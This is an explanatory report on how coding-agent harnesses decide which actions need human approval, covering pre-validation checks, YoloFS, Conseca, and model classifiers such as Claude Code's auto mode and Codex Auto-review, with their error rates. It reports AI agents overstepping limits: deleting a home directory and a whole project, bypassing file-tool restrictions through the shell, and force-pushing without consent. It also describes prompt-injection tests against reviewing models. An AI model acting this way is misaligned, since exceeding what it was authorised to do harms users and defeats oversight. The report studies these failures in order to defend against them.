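A prompt can also make people look at the part that matters. In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), people repeatedly clicked "yes" in the same dialog, where one field showed only a count of the dialogs they had dismissed. The field then changed to an instruction to click "no" and finish early. Only 14% of people with a plain dialog did so the first time the instruction appeared, and highlighting the field in yellow and black made almost no difference (15%). Other designs disabled the "yes" button until the person had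 waited for an animation, swiped the mouse across the field or retyped its contents. With these, between 44% and 74% followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

People with the plain dialog answered more dialogs in the time allowed, which could have made the comparison unfair. But a group that saw only 22 plain dialogs, about as many as people with the slower designs saw, did no better, at 13%. The field had also contained nothing useful until then, which gave participants good reason to ignore it, so the low figures reflect learned irrelevance as well as habituation.

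*Harder to Ignore?* (2014), a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that saw few repetitions. More repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third with the plain dialog, but caused no decline with the two designs that made people interact with the field itself. This is the best evidence that a design can resist habituation, but the original task lasted five minutes, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of use.

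These designs slow people down. Swiping took a median of 37 seconds on the first attempt and under five with practice. Delay alone may not improve judgement. In another of the 2013 experiments, an extra five seconds of waiting reduced approvals of a harmless permission request as much as approvals of a dangerous one. Noticing a warning sign doesn't always stop people either. During pilot tests, some people recognised that a software publisher's name was misspelt but still installed the program, often because they trusted their antivirus software.

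### From warnings to approval requests

The look-alike effect applies to coding agents. If a harness uses the same window for running tests and for deleting a database, every harmless test run trains the user to dismiss the deletion request too. Designers can make a few serious requests look different and have the approver interact with the important field, for example by retyping the name of the branch to delete. They can't do this for every request, because even four extra seconds on each of fifty prompts adds more than three minutes to a session, and a developer who finds that annoying can switch to a mode that doesn't ask. Similarly, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reports that some nurses deliberately disabled alarms on patient monitors after earlier experience of fatigue.

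Asking a user again about a decision she has already made wastes her attention, just as repeating reminders that clinicians had already overridden wasted theirs. But the same command can do something different the next time. For example, "npm run analyze" will if someone has changed the script it runs. A harness can safely skip the repeat request only if both the command and what it will do are unchanged.

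Chrome's redesign is a poorer model for approval requests. It succeeded by pushing people towards the safe choice, and leaving a website is usually only a minor inconvenience. Refusing an agent's action stops work the user asked for, and most actions that agents request approval for are harmless. A layout that made refusal more attractive would mostly lead users to block good actions, and it would not help them tell which ones were bad.

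Approval requests also differ from drug alerts and browser warnings in what triggers them. Alerts and warnings appear because software has detected a possible problem, even if it is often wrong. An approval request may appear only because a standing rule covers that type of action, with no sign that this particular action is unusual. Learned irrelevance should therefore be worse for approval requests, and changing their colours won't fix it. Pre-validation could help if it removed requests that need no human decision, so that more of the remaining ones deserved attention.

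Finally, attention-drawing designs work best when the designer knows which field matters. In the software-installation dialog with the misspelt publisher, a single name revealed the danger. When an agent is told to "clean up old branches", the danger may come from several facts combined, such as the branches' age, their location on a shared server and a release planned for the next day. The user could retype every branch name correctly and still not think about the release.

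## What can be checked before a person is asked?

Pre-validation should stop a command that is malformed, names something that doesn't exist or breaks a fixed limit before it reaches a person for approval. The AWS guidance *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends running automated tests first on changes to an agent's own configuration, so that a change that fails them "never consumes human review time". The same order suits the actions an agent proposes while it works.

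It makes sense to run the fastest checks first. Checking a command's form takes milliseconds, while later checks need queries or a trial run and often depend on earlier results.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on what these checks have to catch. ("YOLO mode" means running an agent with approvals switched off.) It covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. Failures in the harness contributed to 218 reports, the model's mistakes to 168 and problems with user review to 105, with some overlap. People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than a near miss, so the reports are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen.

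### Form, existence and ownership

Each tool has a schema, which lists the arguments it accepts and their types. Comparing a call with the schema catches errors such as a missing order number or a word where an amount should be. The check takes almost no time, and the agent can usually fix the error itself.

The schema is little help with shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs, because the harness receives each command as one piece of text, and any text fits the schema. A valid command can also do something the agent didn't intend. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, which "~" stands for in a shell. A harness should therefore expand such shorthand into full paths before running other checks, so that they apply to the home directory rather than to "~".

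The next check looks up whether the target exists and who owns it. It catches misspelt and invented names, and it would have caught the agent in Anthropic's incident log that tried to cancel another person's computing job. It requires a query for each target, and the checking software needs permission to read the records.

This check fails when the records don't show the kind of ownership that matters. A coding agent usually runs with the user's own privileges, so the computer lists the user as the owner of every file either of them creates. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. To catch that, the harness would have needed its own list of the files the agent had created.

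A lookup sometimes finds more than one possible target. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "email Mike about the project update" and an agent that picks the wrong Mike. Software can detect that the address book contains two Mikes, which is a good reason to ask, because it can't tell which one the user meant.

### Fixed rules and limits

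Díaz and colleagues describe a policy engine, software outside the model that applies standing rules to each action. In their example, the engine blocks purchases over $500 and requires the user's approval for those between $100 and $500. A rule can also depend on earlier steps. For instance, the engine might stop an agent from emailing outsiders just after reading data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves.

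Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time, so developers can test them in advance, but writing and maintaining them takes work. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, comes with 120 rules for shell commands, which take up 4,700 lines of code. Limits on single actions also leave gaps. If only purchases of $100 or more need approval, an agent can make six $90 purchases, spending $540, without approval, so the software has to keep running totals as well.

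Rules that match a command's text are especially unreliable. They contributed to 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. A rule against "rm", the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop an agent from deleting them with "unlink", "find" or a line of Python. In another 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools, but agents could bypass those restrictions through the shell. An agent that couldn't open a file with the built-in reading tool could print its contents with "cat".

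Stricter rules have a different problem, which is that people switch them off. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Rules also miss context. An agent that sends an email after reading a document may be doing what the user asked or leaking information, and Díaz and colleagues point out that the two are hard to tell apart with a simple rule.

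### Dry runs

A dry run computes what an action would change without making the change. Git can list the branches a command would delete from a server. A database can delete rows provisionally, count them and then restore them. The system can then apply its remaining rules to the change itself, and the approver can review that change, however the command is written.

Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. One prompt showed "python3 setup.py", which is as opaque as "npm run analyze". Long commands are no easier to judge. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for both words.

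A dry run takes time, and many tools don't offer one. Its results can also go out of date if somebody changes the target before the action runs. Arbitrary scripts are the hardest case, since the only way to find out everything a script will do is generally to run it.

### Current state

A dry run may show that a command will overwrite a file, but not that the file is the only copy. Software has to search for other copies to find that out.

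In git, a hard reset returns the project's files to an earlier saved version. This is harmless if the user has saved all her work in git, but otherwise it can destroy hours of edits. A quick command shows whether any work is unsaved. Similarly, pushing code to a repository shares it with a team if the repository is private, but publishes it, along with any passwords left in it, if the repository is public. A query to the hosting service shows whether the repository is public.

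These checks take little effort to run, but somebody has to work out beforehand which facts matter for which action, and that list will never be complete. The records also have gaps. Git doesn't track files on a project's ignore list, and Zhong and colleagues note that these are often sensitive or large. An agent could delete a settings file full of passwords while Git reported no unsaved work.

Checking for another copy matters because much of the damage is permanent. Where the outcome was known, users recovered easily in 31% of reports, recovered with substantial effort in 29%, and could not fully undo the harm in the other 40%.

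### The precedent in infrastructure tools

Engineers who manage servers already follow a similar sequence. HashiCorp's tool Terraform creates and changes servers, networks and databases. An engineer edits a description of what should exist, and Terraform compares it with what does exist and produces a plan listing what it would create, change or delete. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that making the plan changes nothing, and that if the engineer saves it, Terraform will later perform only the changes it lists.

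According to HashiCorp's *Run states and stages*, the hosted version can next estimate the cost of the planned resources, then test the plan against the organisation's policies, and then wait for an authorised person to approve it. If the plan breaks a "hard-mandatory" policy, the run ends before anyone can approve it. If it breaks a "soft-mandatory" one, the run pauses until someone with permission to override policies lets it continue. An engineer who can approve ordinary changes doesn't necessarily have that permission.

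The policies apply to the computed plan, so a ban on deleting databases holds however the engineer worded the edit. The approver also sees the computed plan. *Add an approval plan step to an infrastructure stage*, from the company Harness, lists what the company's approval step displays: the resources added, deleted and changed, the estimated cost, and the policy rules evaluated so far.

Terraform's previews are incomplete in places. A sample plan from HashiCorp marks an identifier "(known after apply)" because it won't exist until Terraform creates the resource. More importantly, Terraform handles only types of resource that somebody has already described to it in code, whereas an agent with a shell can run any command. The engineer using Terraform also describes the desired result in detail, as NASA's specifications do, while an agent may have only a sentence of instructions.

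### Plan, validate, execute

A similar pattern for agents is called "Plan-Validate-Execute". The name comes from *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a third party's notes on a conference talk by Nicolas Lidzborski of Google. Before a high-stakes, irreversible action, the agent lists what it intends to do. A gatekeeper compares the list with policy and the user's intent, and the action runs only if it passes. A companion page, *Plan-Validate-Execute Pattern*, adds that the plan must be structured. Software can check a record that contains the recipient's ID and the attached document, but not a sentence like "I'll email John about the contract". The gatekeeper can then allow the action, ask the user or block it.

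Google's own publications describe such a gate without using that name. The policy engine of Díaz and colleagues has the same outcomes. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports that a central policy engine governs Workspace's user confirmations and its rules on which tools may follow one another. In Workspace Studio, Google's product for building automations, administrators can set rules on the data a step uses and on who will see its output. The step then runs, stops or waits for the user to confirm (Quinney, 2026, *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*). However, only the third party's pages describe the structured plan.

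Those pages also describe a gate that compares actions with the user's intent without using a language model. This is hard because fixed code can check a recipient against a list but can't work out which John the user meant. Conseca, a research prototype listed on the talk's resource page, *Surviving the Perfect Storm*, partly achieves this. In Conseca, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a model writes a new set of rules for each task, and ordinary code enforces them. When a user asked for replies to urgent work emails, the rules blocked all deletions and let the agent send mail only from her account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line.

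The model that writes the rules receives the user's request and other trusted information, but not the contents of the emails. An attacker therefore can't change the rules by planting instructions in an email. However, the model also can't predict what the agent will need for a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

### Where a failed proposal should go

When Conseca refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, such as "We are not deleting any emails in this task." The agent can then try something else without the user seeing the failed attempt. This is the right way to handle most failures, because an agent can correct a bad argument faster than a person can read about it. The reason matters because models can't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback, according to research cited in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*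 (Huang and Zhou, 2026). The paper describes a repair loop in which the agent keeps trying until an external test passes.

Refusals reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In a trial of 20 file and email tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 with no rules, 12.0 under Conseca and none under a fixed ban on all changes. Some tasks failed because the agent couldn't continue after being refused a step it didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty summary file. The trial used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, and current agents would probably find another way to finish the task more often.

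That persistence is useful after a typing error, but it is dangerous after a prohibition because the agent may look for another command with the same effect, as agents did with "cat". A harness should therefore distinguish errors the agent may fix from results it may not cause. For a prohibition, the returned reason should name the forbidden result ("do not read this file by any method"), and the harness should enforce the rule on the file itself.

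Repeated failure is a good reason to involve the person. Conseca's agent stops after as many as ten refusals and reports that it "could not complete" the task, without asking the user for help. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave user overrides to future work. By then the agent has probably misunderstood the task or run into a rule it would have to break to finish, and only a person can change the task or the rule. Three or four failures might be enough to justify asking, though the right number is a guess. The agent should ask about the obstacle, for example whether it may write to a folder outside the project, because a user who sees only the latest failed command would have to do the agent's debugging.

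### When a check gives no answer

A check can also time out, return an error or find no record. A system that fails closed treats any of these as a failure. HashiCorp's hosted service gives an external check ten minutes to respond and then counts it as failed, which ends the run if the check had to pass before the change was made. But if the cost estimate fails, the run continues. Continuing is reasonable when the estimate only informs the approver, who should then see that it is missing, but it would be a mistake if a spending limit depended on the estimate.

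If a reviewer doesn't answer an approval request, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends passing it to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action.

When checks fail closed, one broken checking service can stop every agent that relies on it, and users will look for a way around it. Users do this with sandboxes, which often block legitimate work, such as building a project. Some harnesses respond by offering to run the command again without the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues report that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely. The offer is also a poor question to ask, because it shows the user the command but little about what the command will do outside the sandbox.

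A harness should retry a failed lookup before it interrupts anyone. If the retry fails, it should send the question to a person only if they might know the answer. For example, an overseer may know whether a colleague still needs a branch, but can't help with a server that isn't responding.

### A filesystem that holds changes back

For scripts that have no dry run, Zhong and colleagues built a substitute called YoloFS. It is a filesystem, the layer of software through which programs read and write files, and sits between the agent and the real disk. The agent's commands run normally, but YoloFS keeps every change in a holding area until the user accepts it. The agent can't accept its own changes, but after each command it receives a list of the files that changed and can restore the files to an earlier state.

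Holding changes back doesn't protect secrets, because nobody can undo a read. When a program tries to access a file in a protected location, YoloFS pauses the program and prompts the user to allow or deny access to that file. If she doesn't answer in time, it denies access. Her decision can become a rule for that file whichever command accesses it, which closes the gap left by rules based on command text.

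In one experiment, Claude Code carried out 11 ordinary-looking tasks, such as tidying code, in which the command secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for trouble. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One of these involved a deployment script that copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude took to be normal for a deployment.

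Those three cases are the ones that facts alone can't settle, because whether the deletion was wrong depends on what the user wanted. YoloFS leaves them for her final review, but the experiment had no human reviewers, so it didn't test whether she would notice a wrong deletion. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code. In a large project, the list of changes could run to thousands of files, and the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied left most silent defects unfixed even in short tasks.

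YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 single file operations, Claude Code stopped for the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without, and it succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). Codex also averaged 0.4 by using a sandbox. These counts leave out the final review, where the user does some of the postponed work in one batch. YoloFS can hold back only changes to files, not emails that an agent sends or deletions it makes on a remote server.

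### "Clean up old branches" after the checks

The agent would delete the branches on a remote server, so the deletion needs the other checks. Suppose the agent's pattern matches 14 branches and the team allows at most 20 deletions at a time.

| Check | What the software finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The command is valid and selects 14 branches | It passes |
| Existence and ownership | All 14 exist; the user started eight and colleagues started six | It passes, and the harness keeps the names |
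| Rules and limits | One colleague's branch is protected; 14 is under the limit | The agent gets the reason and proposes the other 13 |
| Dry run | The server would delete those 13 and change nothing else | It passes |
| Current state | The main version includes the work on ten branches; three colleagues' branches hold work found nowhere else on the server | The harness can't see whether colleagues have copies, so it assumes they don't |

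The user never learns about the protected branch, because the agent has already removed it from the proposal. Software has completed the four sanity checks from the earlier list and gathered the facts for the five questions that involve both fact and intent. A team could go further and forbid agents from deleting colleagues' unmerged work. The harness would then send the proposal back again, and the agent would return with ten branches that could be deleted without losing code.

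Even then, somebody has to ask the user whether she wanted to delete branches from the shared server, including two that colleagues started, or only to tidy up her own machine.

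## Can a model judge intent in the person's place?

The only question left after the checks on the branch clean-up was whether the user meant to include the shared server. Instead of asking her, a harness can have a second language model read what she wrote and decide. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google Chrome all use a model this way.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's standing rules to each action. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory, since the user can review those edits later through version control. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to the classifier, the second model that takes the approver's place.

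The classifier judges an action in one or two stages. In the first, Anthropic has it answer yes or no without reasoning and tells it to err towards blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first answer is to block, the classifier receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Only the closing instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

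The classifier has more than twenty default rules, written in ordinary prose, for blocking actions such as permanently destroying data, disabling logs and deploying to production. Anthropic divides them into hard and soft rules. A hard rule applies whatever the user says, and the built-in one forbids sending data to outside parties. A soft rule doesn't apply if the action matches a listed exception or the user has described that exact action in a message. A general request such as "clean up the repo" isn't specific enough to override a soft rule.

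The classifier also has instructions for interpreting what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. An approval normally covers one action. If the user says "don't push", that holds until she withdraws it, even if the agent thinks the reason for it has passed. However, Anthropic warns that such a limit, unlike a deny rule, can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session, because the classifier rereads it from the conversation each time.

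### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls.

The classifier does not receive the agent's prose, because an agent can argue for its own actions. An agent that wants to delete a branch might write that the user implicitly approved the deletion earlier, and a classifier given that text might accept the claim. The classifier also does not receive tool results, because files and web pages can contain an attacker's instructions.

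Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on a set of overeager actions when it received the agent's prose and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages to judge intent, and it has little other evidence to use.

Under this design, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the same design makes the classifier resistant to planted instructions.

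Delegation also makes intent harder to judge. An agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, which has its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instruction appears in place of the user's message, so any task would look as if the user had authorised it. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request.

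### What the error rates mean

In March 2026, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. A false alarm is a harmless action the classifier blocked, and a miss is a dangerous action it allowed.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
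| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced the false alarms from about 850 to about 40. A developer whose agent takes 500 such actions in a day would see about two wrong blocks instead of 42. The agent could keep working at either rate, because it receives the refusal and usually finds another way, but 42 refusals a day would make it much slower and tempt people to turn the classifier off.

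Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal. Gusto takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but a count of refusals doesn't show how many were correct.

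The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it is probably an average over several runs.) The set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because every case is one that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. A larger sample collected the same way would have the same gap, and the missing cases may be harder for a model to notice too. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

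### When the classifier takes a remark for consent

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but then treated something the user had said as authorisation for it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes submitted for colleagues to review), without mentioning force-pushing. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new one.

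These are errors about intent, the part of the decision an approver is supposed to supply. A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't have prevented them. The classifier had to infer how far the user's consent went, but the person who typed "Clean up the PR" would have known whether she wanted its history rewritten.

The second stage may encourage this mistake. It is meant to release actions that the first stage blocked too hastily, and the user's messages are the natural place to look for a reason to release them. In the 52 cases, it released about five dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked.

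Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Part of the difficulty may be that users' requests are ambiguous. Suppose 100 people type "clean up old branches", and 70 mean only their local branches while 30 also mean the ones on the server. A classifier given only those words has to treat all 100 alike. Allowing the remote deletion permits 70 cases of overreach, and blocking it raises 30 false alarms. A more capable model would have the same problem unless it had other evidence of what a particular user meant. Auto mode is supposed to block the deletion in this case, so the 30 have to repeat their request more precisely.

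But "Clean up the PR" is a simpler case. Under Anthropic's rules, it doesn't authorise a force-push, so the classifier was wrong to allow one. A better model could make fewer errors of that kind. The March classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more information about the actions it reviews. If a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives a report of whether there is any. For a push, it receives the destination's status: public, private or on the user's list of trusted places. This kind of pre-validation leaves the classifier with less to infer, and it would also help a human approver.

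Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after some of these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

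The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But the combined 7% figure also covers attacks Anthropic had studied, and all the attacks in the retest were deliberately malicious. Sending passwords to a stranger is wrong whatever the user's exact words were, so the retest can't show whether the classifier still mistakes a loose remark for consent. The August article gives no new miss rate for overeager actions.

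Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run a test of planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier can account for very little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with auto mode off.

### Codex and Chrome

OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for Codex, but it reviews only requests to go outside the sandbox. In the internal snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 were requests to leave it, and each would have interrupted somebody under manual approval. Auto-review refused seven of these requests. The agent found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

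The two companies made opposite choices about what evidence to give the reviewing model. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, explains that the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, though not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, such as by reading a file, but it rarely does. It can therefore check where a job number came from, which auto mode's classifier can't. However, the agent's arguments and anything an attacker has planted in a file can also influence it. The published figures don't show which choice is better, because each company used its own test cases.

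In the Trajectory Labs test, planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19% of attempts with full access and in 5.8% with Auto-review. So a reviewer that reads tool results can still stop most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.8% may be out of date.

Trębacz and colleagues measured usability as the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer also approved, which was 99.1%. This is a weak test of judgement because a reviewer that approved every request would score 100%. Users also approve nearly everything, and some of those approvals were presumably mistakes. They also report that stronger models were better at both recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. The reviewer in April was GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting, so there was room to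 improve.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's version for the browser, a model called the User Alignment Critic that checks each action the agent proposes against the user's stated goal. If the user asked for a T-shirt, adding one to the basket serves that goal. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the web page's content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Chrome's agent also asks the user before it visits banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it is meant to pause before it pays for something or sends a message.

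| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reads and local file edits | Requests to leave the sandbox | Each action the browser agent proposes |
| Evidence | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and results | User's goal, description of the action |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user | Stops the agent's turn | Can return control to the user |
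| Misses on overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | No published figure |

### Tests with ambiguous instructions

AmPermBench is a set of 128 requests whose general aim is clear but whose limits are not. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test auto mode in April. The requests were for Claude to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some named the target exactly, while others were as loose as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The targets sat alongside similar items that belonged to other people or to live systems.

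Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and Ji and colleagues compared each one with a list of permitted targets.

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits, not reviewed (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode allowed 81% of the unauthorised actions. Many of those were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never receives. But the classifier also allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review, and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Anthropic uses requests like "Clean up old branches" to show what auto mode stops, but the classifier reviewed all the branch deletions and allowed 17 of the 22 unauthorised ones (77%).

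The classifier blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it did not become much more accurate. When the task involved live systems or shared resources, auto mode's false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. A reviewer that could tell which targets the user meant should have reduced the misses without blocking so many authorised actions.

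These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues stress. Anthropic collected overreach from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test ran one agent model once per request. Another Claude model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The number of false alarms is also somewhat inflated, because the agent often retried blocked restarts one at a time and each new refusal counted as another false alarm.

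The answer key is also open to dispute, because Ji and colleagues decided in advance what each vague request permitted. They counted "could use attention" as permission to cancel the job, but a classifier that Anthropic has told to be strict about orders might reasonably refuse to allow that. Some of the "errors" are therefore disagreements about what a vague request authorises, and there was no real user to ask.

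Models do much better when somebody has written the permission down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept an action such as a refund fixed and varied the evidence about who had allowed it. For example, a delegation was still active in one version, but its owner had withdrawn it in another. Two of the eight automated reviewers they tested agreed with security experts in all 160 cases. Others did badly, and one allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. But the perfect scores show that a model can follow a clear record of permission, so the missing record is a likely source of trouble in AmPermBench, alongside any weakness in the model.

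Adding a second reviewer can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block legitimate requests. On 1,215 access requests from public software examples, one of the two reviewers with perfect scores made a single wrong approval. Requiring the other reviewer to agree prevented that mistake but blocked 171 legitimate requests.

Some errors that look like misjudged intent are errors of fact, because a command such as "npm run analyze" doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes the build folder in one project and the source code in another.

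Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy, gives a model a short report of what happened, and undoes everything if the model objects. On tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the matching tasks in which the tool was safe. The comparison included auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it doesn't measure the performance of Anthropic's product. Wu and colleagues also built the tasks to test the weakness that Caper addresses. Still, the result supports giving a model reviewer the same facts about consequences that a person would need.

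### Tired approvers and ambiguous instructions

Anthropic argues for letting a model decide by comparing it with how people actually behave. Its classifier caught far more planted commands than the 1,053 testers did, however long the session. It can also judge intent when the user's words are clear. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The classifier detected that the role went far beyond the request, whereas a person reviewing their fiftieth prompt of the day might well have approved it.

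The opposing argument is that when an instruction has two reasonable meanings, only the user can say which one she meant. Both companies partly accept this. Anthropic warns in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to stop ambiguous or high-risk actions until a person explicitly approves them.

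Some of auto mode's enthusiastic users make a similar distinction. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but checks each of Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks every tool call by hand when he works on production systems. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they can't show how common the habit is, but they are unlikely to be biased against the classifier.

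One argument for letting the model judge intent is that users leave evidence of what they want. A remark from an hour ago may show that the user meant only her own branches, and a capable model might make the connection when she has forgotten saying it. She may also never have thought about the remote branches, in which case she has no earlier decision to recall and has to make one now. And if she approves the request without reading it, her knowledge doesn't help, because the approval gives no information about what she wanted.

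The evidence for the two positions comes from different kinds of request. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were dangerous whatever the tester wanted, and AmPermBench had no human approvers. So neither test shows whether a user would do better than the model when asked about her own ambiguous instruction. She probably would if she paid attention, because she has information the model lacks.

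The two positions seem compatible if the model handles clear requests and passes ambiguous ones to the user. But the model then has to detect when it can't tell what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, so a system that consulted the user only when the classifier was uncertain might not have asked about those actions.

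## Which actions should reach a person, and when?

Because a classifier's uncertainty doesn't reliably show when to ask for approval, a harness should also base that decision on how much harm an action could do and whether the approver is likely to notice a problem.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that an action is unwanted, L the loss if it runs anyway, and c the chance that the approver catches an unwanted action. Let k be the direct loss from asking, which includes the approver's time, the delay and any good actions refused by mistake. Let a be the extra loss to expect because asking uses up attention and later requests get a less careful review.

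If the harness runs the action without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the approver still lets through a share 1 − c of the unwanted actions, so the expected cost is p × (1 − c) × L + k + a. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

p × c × L > k + a

An action with a 1% chance of being unwanted and a possible loss of $10,000 has an expected loss of $100. An approver who catches 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would prevent $13.60 of that loss on average, while one who catches 90% would prevent $90.

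Suppose each request takes a minute of a developer's time, worth $1.50. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, roughly a quarter of a percentage point per prompt. If 20 requests with the same stakes follow, one more prompt's decline adds about $4.80 in expected losses. Asking therefore costs $6.30 in total. Either approver is worth asking, though asking the less attentive one saves only $7.30 after costs.

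The answer changes if a good classifier has already reviewed the action. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, so if it allows an action, the chance that the action is bad falls from 1% to about 0.11%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. At those rates, with $10,000 at stake, asking a tired approver prevents about 58 cents of loss on average. That is far less than asking costs, so asking about every action the classifier allows is a poor use of time.

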